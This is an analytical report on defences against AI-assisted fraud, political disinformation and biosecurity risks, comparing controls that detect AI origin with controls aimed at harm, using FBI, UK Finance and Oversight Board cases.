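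## Fraud

A scammer has to reach someone, win their trust, tell them where to send money, get the payment through and withdraw the money before anyone freezes it. Blocking any one of these steps can prevent the loss.

| Step | Origin-based control | Harm-based control |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact** | Flag a synthetic voice, face or profile | Check who is advertising or selling, and remove known scams |
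| **Trust** | Warn the victim that a voice or face is synthetic | Tell the victim that others have reported the same scheme |
| **Instruction to pay** | The same warning, if it arrives in time | Call back on a known number, or require a second approver |
| **Transfer** | Almost none, because the bank sees a payment and not the conversation | Check the payee's name, delay the payment, question the customer |
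| **Withdrawal** | Detect a synthetic face when a criminal opens the receiving account | Freeze the money and trace it through other accounts |

### Before anyone pays

Many British scams start outside the banks. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that online platforms were the source of 58% of cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which scammers trick victims into sending the money themselves, in the first half of 2026. Phone networks were the source of 16%. Banks know which adverts led to losses, and this information helps a platform more than knowing which adverts are AI-generated, because honest businesses also make adverts with AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which a large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts by using this kind of shared intelligence. AI companies can also ban scammers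 from their products.

Investment scams often take months to build trust, which gives defenders time to step in. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes Operation Level Up, in which agents identify people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and tell them so. They notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though nobody can know how much more they would have sent. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. Telling her that a chatbot had written some of the messages would have been a weaker warning, since honest firms also use chatbots.

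### What the FBI's AI figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
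| **Business email compromise** | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| **Tech support scams** | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| **Romance and confidence scams** | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| **All types** | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to pay the wrong account. Distress scams, the FBI's term for calls like the one Deborah Del Mastro received, account for little of the money lost. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them.

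The 4% figure depends on what victims noticed, so it is not the true share of fraud that involves AI. Someone who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and total investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't prove that, since it would look the same if AI were rare. But in the Gallup survey, 12% of reported scams involved AI, and that figure also relies on victims' impressions.

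The figures can also overstate AI's role. A complaint might mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, and a scam that did use AI might have worked without it. AI's share of fraud is therefore probably well above 4% if it includes any use of AI, but much less certain if it includes only losses that AI caused. The figures can't show a trend because 2025 was the first year the FBI tracked AI this way.

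### Checks at the moment of payment

The simplest check is to call back on a known number, as the FTC advises; Which?, a British consumer group, gives similar advice. A scammer may control the incoming call and can put any number in an email, but usually can't answer calls to the number on an old invoice or in the victim's phone. The exception is a criminal who has taken over the real number, for example by moving it to another phone, which is called SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise. A callback is also little use against a fake investment firm, because the victim has no earlier number for it.

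A payee-name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. If a builder's invoice gives a criminal's account number, the bank warns the customer that the builder's name doesn't match the account. The check helps with what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, where the victim means to pay someone real but the money goes elsewhere. These scams caused over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 but under a quarter in 2025, although name checks were only one of several changes in that period. The check doesn't help when the name matches but the payee is a criminal, as in most investment scams.

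A payment delay gives the bank time to ask questions and the victim time to think. The bank's software looks for signs such as a new payee or an unusual amount, and holds the riskiest payments while staff contact the customer. Bank staff call this conversation "breaking the spell". Knowing when to start the conversation is harder in a romance scam, because victims make 9.7 payments on average and the early ones tend to be small.

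Staff in bank branches can do the same. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. While the roofers waited outside in a van, a member of staff called the police, who arrested them. A test for AI would not have helped these customers. UK Finance credits the Banking Protocol, the scheme under which branch staff alert the police, with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025.

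### Making both banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The customer's bank normally has five business days to refund up to £85,000 per claim, and then recovers half from the firm that received the money. It can deduct up to £100, or refuse a customer who was not careful enough, but it usually can't do either if the customer was vulnerable. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

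Splitting refunds evenly between the victim's bank and the firm holding the criminal's account matters most for prevention. Many large banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but the firm holding the criminal's account generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for such accounts. It now owes £5,000 when a victim is refunded for a £10,000 scam.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which examined the rule's first year for the regulator, estimated that losses were about 21% lower than before the rule, equivalent to £73 million a year. The estimate used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of payments over Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers. The evaluation compared the year from October 2024 with April to December 2023, leaving out the months between because firms were already preparing.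 It dated each scam by when the victim paid, counted only scams reported within six months, and adjusted for a summer peak.

Every firm came under the rule at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The evidence that the rule reduced fraud comes from which firms improved most. The fraud rate dropped by 52% to 94% at the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, but by at most 23% at the five that had received the least, and at some of those it did not drop at all. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next anyway, so this pattern is only suggestive. Interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code called it "the main driver behind the investment" in new fraud controls, including payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

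The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, attributed the whole £73 million fall to it. Frontier Economics concluded only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. It also estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the full £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Some scammers may have moved to international payments. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell in line with the rest, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule, partly through scammers' use of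 AI.

### Why another count shows losses rising

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, found that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) argued that data based on transaction dates are incomplete, because victims of investment and romance scams may not realise they were scammed for months or years. Its own figures date each case by when the bank closed the claim, and include larger businesses and international payments, which the rule does not cover.

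Both counts can be right. Suppose someone paid a fake investment fund in March 2024 and reported it a year later. UK Finance would count the loss in 2025, after the rule began, while Frontier Economics would date it to March 2024. Evidence in the evaluation suggests that investment scams may take as long as 18 months to report on average. They also account for most of the recent increase:

| APP losses, by year of closed claim | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
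|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment scams** | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| **All other types** | £351.9m | £325.9m | £354.9m |
| **Total** | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |

Losses outside investment scams rose by 9% between 2024 and 2025 but by less than 1% between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics used 2023 as its baseline, so the choice of starting year also explains some of the disagreement. The rise in international scams, which the UK Finance total includes, explains some of it too.

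The reporting lag becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, APP losses were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases were 25% higher. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which buyers usually notice fairly soon because the goods never arrive. Frontier Economics had also seen small purchase scams increasing in spring and summer 2025. The most likely explanation is that the rule made domestic losses in its first year lower than they would otherwise have been, but that APP fraud as a whole is still growing.

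### Freezing money that has already left

Criminals usually move stolen money through several accounts, so recovery depends on speed. When a victim reports a bank transfer quickly, the FBI's recovery team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. If it has already been moved, the team can follow it to the next bank. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 such cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%.

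Information about an account used in a fraud can also protect the next victim. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer sent $1.3 million to the wrong account after receiving false instructions by email, and the FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and contacted the city's bank, which established that the instructions were false and recalled the payment. The banks needed to know about the account, but not who or what had written the emails.

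The 58% rate applies to a small and favourable group of cases. The frozen money equalled about 3% of all losses reported to IC3. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which scammers can move without going through a bank that could freeze it. British firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims under the new rule.

### The Arup video call

Early in 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud against a company later identified as Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance worker received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. He sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

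This is a good case for an origin-based control. No finance chief has a reason to appear at a meeting as a synthetic copy, so a reliable on-screen warning would have exposed the fraud before the first transfer. But such a warning would have required a detector that worked on compressed video from whatever tool the criminals chose, and the academic detectors described earlier did little better than guessing on output from new generators. A watermark would have helped only if that tool added one and the meeting software checked for it.

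A callback would have worked, since the fraud came to light as soon as the employee contacted head office. But he thought the video call had already verified the request, and being asked to keep it secret discouraged him from checking again. A company can fix this by requiring a callback for every large payment to a new account, so that an employee who calls back is following procedure, not doubting the boss. A second approver would also have helped, provided that person confirmed the request independently instead of just joining the same call.

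Bank controls would have been less certain to prevent the loss. A payee-name check would have failed if the criminals had supplied the real names on the accounts. A bank might have noticed 15 large transfers to five unfamiliar accounts, and holding the first could have saved nearly all the money, but only if someone had then asked a person who was not on the call. The British refund rule would not have helped even in Britain, because Arup is too large to qualify and the loss was hundreds of times the limit.

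### When detecting a fake is the control

In all these cases, a defender could stop the fraud without determining whether AI was involved, but remote identity checks depend on detecting synthetic faces and voices. Someone opening an account on a phone typically photographs an identity document and then takes a short video of their face. Software compares the two faces and tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. If it accepts a synthetic face, the check has failed. A bank that identifies callers by comparing their voices with stored voiceprints has the same problem, because a good voice clone is designed to match.

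Criminals can attack a face check by holding a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera, or by feeding a synthetic video directly into the software in place of the camera's signal. The second method leaves no screen edges or reflections to find, so defenders also need to check that the video came from a real camera on a genuine device. These checks are broader than AI detection because they should also reject an old recording of the real customer, which no AI made.

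Such checks pass the separation test, as in the earlier example of a bank's video check. They also pass the timing test, because the bank sees the result before it opens the account. Evasion is harder to rule out. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, write in the UK Finance report that criminals already use deepfakes and injected selfies to get past identity checks.

The results from 2025 are somewhat encouraging for voice checks. Losses from telephone banking fraud in the UK fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, and cases fell by 22%. UK Finance calls voice biometric software an effective tool against this fraud, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. It gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the software accepted a cloned voice or rejected a real customer. The evidence on identity fraud is mixed. Card accounts opened with stolen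 or fake documents fell by 13% in 2025. But Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports over 220,000 cases filed with the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that period, driven by account takeover and identity fraud.

A bank choosing such a system needs to know how often it accepts current fakes and how often it rejects genuine customers. The bank also needs to limit retries. If a check stops 95% of synthetic faces and each attempt is independent, a criminal has a 40% chance of getting in with ten attempts and a 14% chance with three. Harm-based controls, such as restricting large transfers from new accounts, can reduce some of the remaining risk. The refund rule gives firms more reason to take these precautions, because a firm that lets a criminal open an account with a fake face may have to refund half of whatever scam victims send to that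 account.

### Whether AI changes the priorities

AI could make fraud much worse even if no individual case required checking whether AI was involved. It lets a scammer hold thousands of different conversations at once, and the FBI reports that investment scammers use it this way. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by 52% in the same year. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and organised scam compounds that rely on forced labour were also growing.

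More AI fraud would, in principle, favour origin-based controls. In the earlier example of 1,000 frauds, 300 of them involving AI, marks stopped 48 and a payment delay stopped 50. If AI added another 1,000 frauds, marks would stop 208 and the delay 100. But criminals working at that scale have good reason to choose tools that leave no mark. If only a tenth of the new frauds carried marks, instead of half, marks would stop 80 frauds in total, fewer than the delay's 100.

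A higher volume of fraud attempts also changes which harm-based controls are worth paying for. Software can check the name on every payment at little extra expense, but it takes trained staff to convince victims that they are being scammed and to trace stolen money. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases in a year with a million complaints. If attempts keep rising, automatic checks and action against scam adverts should gain priority over measures that need staff for each victim.

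AI weakens the checks that depend on recognising someone, such as a familiar voice on the phone or a finance chief's face in a meeting. A company can respond by no longer accepting a voice or a face on a call as authority to pay, and it doesn't need to detect any deepfakes to do so.

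## Disinformation

Disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose, does harm through what people come to believe or stop believing. Most frauds end in a payment that a bank can delay, but disinformation has no such final step, so a platform has to act on the post or on the accounts that spread it. Whether it helps to know that AI was involved depends on the kind of deception.

### Four ways to mislead

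| Method | Example | What AI origin reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **False claim** | A post gives the wrong date for an election | Almost nothing, since people and models can both write falsehoods |
| **Real image in a false setting** | Footage of a protest in Serbia, presented as a rally for a Philippine politician | Little, because a camera recorded the scene |
| **Fabricated evidence of an event** | A generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa | That the video is not evidence, though the event may still have happened |
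| **Fake crowd** | One operator posts as thousands of citizens | Something, if it shows that no separate person is behind each account |

Election officials can correct a wrong date without knowing who or what wrote the post. Viewers of real footage need to know where and when it was filmed. The Serbian footage circulated in 2025, days after former president Rodrigo Duterte was transferred to the International Criminal Court. Someone had added Tagalog audio, chants of "Duterte" and text that placed the rally in the Netherlands, according to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook Post of Manipulated Duterte Video*. A detector that examined only the pictures would have correctly classified them as real, but a signed record of the place and time of filming would have shown that the rally was not in the Netherlands.

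Knowing that AI generated a video matters most when the video is supposed to prove that something happened, but the event may have happened anyway. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that AI had probably generated the video, but an attack on the prison had taken place. The example comes from *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

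In a fake crowd, every post may be true and every picture real. The deception is about how many people hold the opinion.

### The 78 election deepfakes of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying it. Later that year, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared such fears with what had happened. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in political content during that year's elections around the world. They judged whether the maker of each item had meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

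Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 election deepfakes they studied. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so 35 of the 74 political cases were meant to deceive. Campaigns and their supporters accounted for 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

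Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for at most a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One item in the database turned out to use a hired stage actor and no AI. The best-known case was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, and it enforces its robocall rules whether or not a caller uses AI.

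Cheap fakes, made by ordinary editing or staging, were far more common than AI-generated ones. One slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. Another cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in its record of misinformation about the 2024 American election. If those were the only two kinds, perfect marking and detection of AI content could have dealt with at most one fake in eight. In Bangladesh, where cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes, the limit would have been below one in twenty.

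The database could include only cases that people had noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have had many gaps. But other counts were also low. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a study that found 215 cases of deceptive electoral deepfakes across 50 countries in 2024.

The cost estimates have a different weakness. A few hundred dollars is little for one video, but 10,000 versions for 10,000 audiences would have cost millions without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that distribution is the bottleneck. People mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so extra material competes for the same audience. This reply is good for posts but weaker for fake accounts, because a large network of convincing accounts can distribute material itself.

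### Elections and a war in 2025 and 2026

Much political AI content is openly AI-made, which low production costs don't explain. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Those risks will remain as video generators improve, but they do little to deter an anonymous account or a foreign government.

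A video posted before Hungary's April 2026 election was hard to classify. In November 2025, a Facebook page about politics posted the eight-second clip, apparently AI-generated, in which the politician Péter Magyar raged about campaign robocalls. Hundreds of users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. In *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta explained that it left the video up without a label because it seemed to be a joke and was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, replied that Meta's threshold for labeling is too high and that the company should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

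Both sides argued about whether the video would deceive people, and neither needed an AI detector to make its case. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures in how platforms enforced their rules during the same election. It focused on political advertising and coordinated fake accounts, which are problems with or without AI.

Fabricated video seems to have mattered more in war than in elections. The BBC reported that three deceptive AI videos of the Israel-Iran conflict drew over 100 million views in total. Voters can usually find other reporting on a candidate, but people under bombardment or cut off by an internet shutdown may have nothing to compare a video with, so a reliable warning about its origin would help them more.

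### Removing accounts for how they behave

Platforms can remove a network of accounts without deciding whether its posts are true or whether AI wrote them. Investigators look for evidence that the accounts are working together while pretending to be separate, or that their owners are lying about who they are.

Timing is one clue to coordination. Suppose two unconnected people each post ten times a day at random moments. Each post by one has about a 0.7% chance of falling in the same minute as a post by the other, so over 50 posts this should happen about 0.35 times on average. If it happens 20 times, the accounts are almost certainly connected, unless both owners were reacting to the same event, such as a football match. Investigators also look for stolen profile pictures, false locations, and shared infrastructure, such as a phone, payment card or internet address used by accounts with supposedly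 different owners.

A Facebook page that called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers posted the Haifa video on the third day of the war. The video showed a generated scene of destruction, was captioned "Live now", and drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it. Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers the same day, but they never reviewed it. Several commenters had already said the video was AI-generated.

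Meta investigated the page only after the Oversight Board asked about it. It then disabled three administrators' accounts: one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner also had a disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. The page and its video disappeared. The Board concluded that enforcing the rules on behaviour accurately could have prevented the harm, whereas measures aimed at individual posts often fail.

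Removing a page also stops its future posts, including any that involve no AI. However, this kind of control does not stop people who spread falsehoods under their own names. Domestic politicians, who do not need fake accounts, are among the most prolific of them.

### Whether a person stands behind an account

Coordinated accounts are easiest to detect when they repeat each other. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI may soon remove that clue. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Each account could have its own slang, interests and daily rhythm. An operator could also train the swarm to imitate the statistical patterns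 of a real grassroots movement.

Earlier disinformation operations were limited because they relied on people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could work around the clock, settle into many communities and test which messages succeed. They say most of the resulting harms could happen, depending on how platforms respond.

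The harm they fear most is a false consensus, because people adjust their views to what others seem to think. A thousand posts against a new law are good evidence of public opinion if a thousand people wrote them, but almost no evidence if one operator wrote them all. In this case, knowing where the posts came from should change what a reader concludes, even when nothing in them is false.

The number of people behind a set of posts is the useful fact, but an AI detector doesn't show it. A perfect detector would flag someone who uses a chatbot to write in a second language, even though that is one person expressing one opinion. It would flag none of the posts from a paid propagandist who runs 50 accounts and types every word himself.

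Proof of personhood tries to establish how many real people are behind a set of accounts. A trusted body checks once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, perhaps using a passport or a face scan, and issues a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, a platform can confirm that an account belongs to one enrolled person without learning which one. An operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would then need 10,000 people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $10 each, that would cost $100,000, whereas unverified accounts might be almost free. Fake crowds would become more expensive but not impossible, which is all that Schroeder and colleagues expect from technical defences.

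The system would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, and a leaked face scan can't be changed the way a password can. Criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who depend on anonymity. Even where posts stay anonymous, the issuer of the credentials could refuse them to critics, which is a serious danger under an authoritarian government that issues its own.

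In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, Leibowicz (2024) called for ways to verify that users are real without sacrificing privacy or anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the check periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and charging a symbolic fee to deter bot networks. A platform could also make verification optional and leave unverified accounts out of its like counts and trending lists. Dissidents could still speak, and it would be harder to make a bot network look like a majority. But this would also leave many real people without credentials out of those counts and lists.

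### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

In July 2024, President Biden announced in a letter posted on X that he was ending his campaign. Conspiracy theories soon spread about whether his signature was genuine. Realistic fakes make such doubts more plausible, and a guilty person can exploit those doubts by calling true evidence fake. The benefit they gain is known as the liar's dividend.

Researchers measured it in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about one of four real politicians making an offensive or embarrassing remark, or watched a video of it in two of the experiments. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more,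 and another blamed the politician's opponents. The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| False claim | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell what is true** | +0.17 | No significant change in 2021 or 2022 |
| **Opponents are behind it** | +0.21 | No significant change in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |

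In the first experiment, claiming that a written report was fake cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claim even won some support from voters of the other party. It was much less effective against video.

It is less clear that the politicians gained by convincing anyone. In one of the 2022 experiments, 44% of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief. Some people may simply have liked that the politician fought back.

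It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on modern fakery. In the experiments, politicians who claimed a story was misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, but only 0.06 more than those who simply denied it, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, but plain denials may work better now that people know about fakes. The experiments couldn't test that.

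The result for video is the most likely to have changed, because the last experiments took place in November 2022, before most people had seen a realistic video made entirely by AI. The Oversight Board noted that during the crises in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, people passed off AI-generated material as real and dismissed real material as fabricated. Schroeder and colleagues add that some propagandists may welcome being caught, because news of the manipulation spreads doubt about everything else.

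### Proving that a recording is real

Marks on AI content do little for someone whose genuine video is being called fake, because a fake can lack a mark too. Marks can even help people pass off real material as fake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) warned that propagandists could put a fake watermark on an image of a real event, or alter it slightly with AI, so that detectors would report it as AI-generated.

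A signature that the camera adds while recording gives an accuser positive evidence that a video is real. Suppose a viewer thinks a damaging video is equally likely to be real or fake. If 10% of deliberate fakes carry an AI mark and no real videos do, finding no mark raises the chance that the video is real from 50% to only 53%. If instead cameras sign 30% of real videos and forgers get a valid signature on 1% of fakes, finding a signature raises that chance from 50% to 97%.

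But by the same figures, an unsigned video now has only a 41% chance of being real, so the 70% of genuine videos that lack a signature become easier to dismiss. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing record can count against a file only if people attach records to everything, including real content. They doubt that this suits open platforms, where many people handle a file and some of them are hostile.

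Camera makers would have to build signing into ordinary phones as well as professional equipment, because bystanders film many of the events that governments most want to deny. Newsrooms would have to keep the chain of signed records intact and store the original file for anyone who challenges the published version. When an eyewitness sends an unsigned clip, journalists would still need to verify it as careful ones already do, using methods such as speaking to the person who filmed it and comparing landmarks and weather. The newsroom could then add its own signature to the clip, staking its reputation on those checks.

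A trusted organisation can sometimes help without any new technology. After Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, a deepfake of him swearing at his opponents circulated with a fake PBS NewsHour label, and PBS used its official channels to disown it. A public archive of everything a broadcaster has aired would let viewers check for themselves whether a clip is real or fake. Neither an archive nor a digital signature will persuade supporters who rally to a politician without caring whether the story is true.

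### What Meta's Oversight Board has asked for

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but not its recommendations. In rulings since 2024, the Board has criticised Meta for focusing too much on whether AI made something, but has also asked for far more AI labels.

| Post | Board's decision | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited video of President Biden, February 2024** | Leave up | Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they never said |
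| **Serbian footage with pro-Duterte chants, November 2025** | Leave up, but should have had a "High Risk" label | Digital alteration and a high risk of deceiving the public |
| **Haifa video, March 2026** | Should have had a "High Risk AI" label | A similar risk, and the use of AI |
| **Sexualised deepfake of a woman, June 2026** | Remove | AI impersonation without consent |
| **Deepfake of a Scottish councillor, September 2026** | Remove | Hate speech against refugees |
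| **AI video of a Buddhist monk, December 2026** | Leave up, but should have had an "AI Info" label | Disclaimers, and no breach of the fraud rules |

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a video edited without AI to make it look as if Biden was touching his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media applied only to AI, so the video didn't break it. According to a later TechSpot article, the Board objected that the rules focused on the use of AI rather than on deception.

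In 2024, in its first attempt at wider labelling, Meta began to put "Made with AI" on images, including photographs in which people had used an AI tool only to extend the background. After complaints, it changed the label to "AI Info" and planned to take account of how much AI editing an image contained. Leibowicz argues that the amount of editing is no better as a test of whether content misleads, because changing one word of a real speech can be enough to mislead.

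Meta now also has a "High Risk" label for altered content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and a "High Risk AI" version for cases involving AI. The first resembles the harm labels described earlier. As of the Haifa ruling, only Meta's in-house policy staff could apply either label, and neither reduced a post's reach. Meta automatically applied "AI Info" to still images with the right metadata, but a video got it only if the user admitted using AI. The Board observed that the page behind the Haifa video would never have admitted it.

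In its Haifa ruling, the Oversight Board asked Meta to use "High Risk" labels much more often, invest in detectors and show Content Credentials to users. It also asked for a separate set of rules on AI content, so that Meta would not confuse fighting deception with telling people how something was made. The Board did not want posts removed just because they used AI, and its reasons for removal have mostly concerned harm. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), it ordered Meta to remove a fake clip of a councillor because the words accused refugees, as a group, of rape. A real recording of the same words could have broken the same rule. If the clip had not been hate speech, most members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label, though one minority preferred the milder "AI Info" label and another would have removed the clip.

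Sexualised deepfakes are the exception. The Oversight Board held that such AI impersonations are "non-consensual by default", according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). A moderator who sees a revealing video of a stranger usually can't tell whether she agreed to its publication. Knowing that AI made the video is strong evidence that she didn't, so it rightly changes the moderator's decision.

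The most recent case was mainly about labels. A page that described itself as an "AI narrator" posted a video of a monk who appeared to be on a real peace march, with a link to paid subscriptions. In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), the majority accepted the page's disclaimers, while a minority thought the video was meant to deceive. Viewers could find those disclaimers only by clicking through to the page's profile or the subscription site. An "AI Info" label on the video would have shown them at once that the monk was not real. The Board also asked Meta to stop requiring an urgent appeal for money before treating a post as charity fraud, a change that would apply whether or not a scammer used AI.

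In several of these cases, the main failure was a lack of human review, which came before any question about labels. Users reported the Haifa video, the sexualised deepfake and the councillor's video, but no human at Meta reviewed any of them until the Board stepped in. The councillor herself was among those who complained. On the same day as its ruling on the councillor's video, the Board also ordered the removal of a second video. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes it as showing a health campaigner who appears to give diet advice while eating junk food. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the two rulings made nine recommendations between them.

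Meta was asked, among other things, to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Reviewers would use AI origin to decide which posts to look at first, but would still apply the rules on harm to decide which to remove. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-generated, and staff have time to review 100. If 30% of the AI posts and 10% of the others break the rules, reviewing only AI posts would catch 30 violations, compared with 14 from a random selection. If the two rates were equal, the policy would catch no more violations than random selection, and posts like the Serbian protest footage would wait longer for review.

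## Biosecurity

Biosecurity means protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms and toxins that someone might misuse or release by accident. AI systems can now explain advanced biology and design new biological sequences. But a harmful design can cause harm only after someone physically makes it, which often requires placing an order with a company that can refuse.

### From an idea to an outbreak

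Someone who wanted to cause harm would have to get through several stages. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that each stage after the digital design is a chance to reduce the risk.

| Stage | Possible control | Does it matter whether AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | An AI provider refuses or monitors dangerous requests | The provider already knows, because the model is its own |
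| **Design** | A developer limits what its design tool can do | The developer already knows |
| **Obtaining DNA** | A supplier checks the order and the customer | Very little |
| **Laboratory work** | Institutions and regulators oversee risky research | Very little |
| **Outbreak** | Health services detect, treat and contain the disease | Very little, except to investigators |

AI has changed the first two stages most. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra called for layered defences after scientists showed that AI could be used to produce new viruses. If AI lets more people reach the third stage, the checks there become more important.

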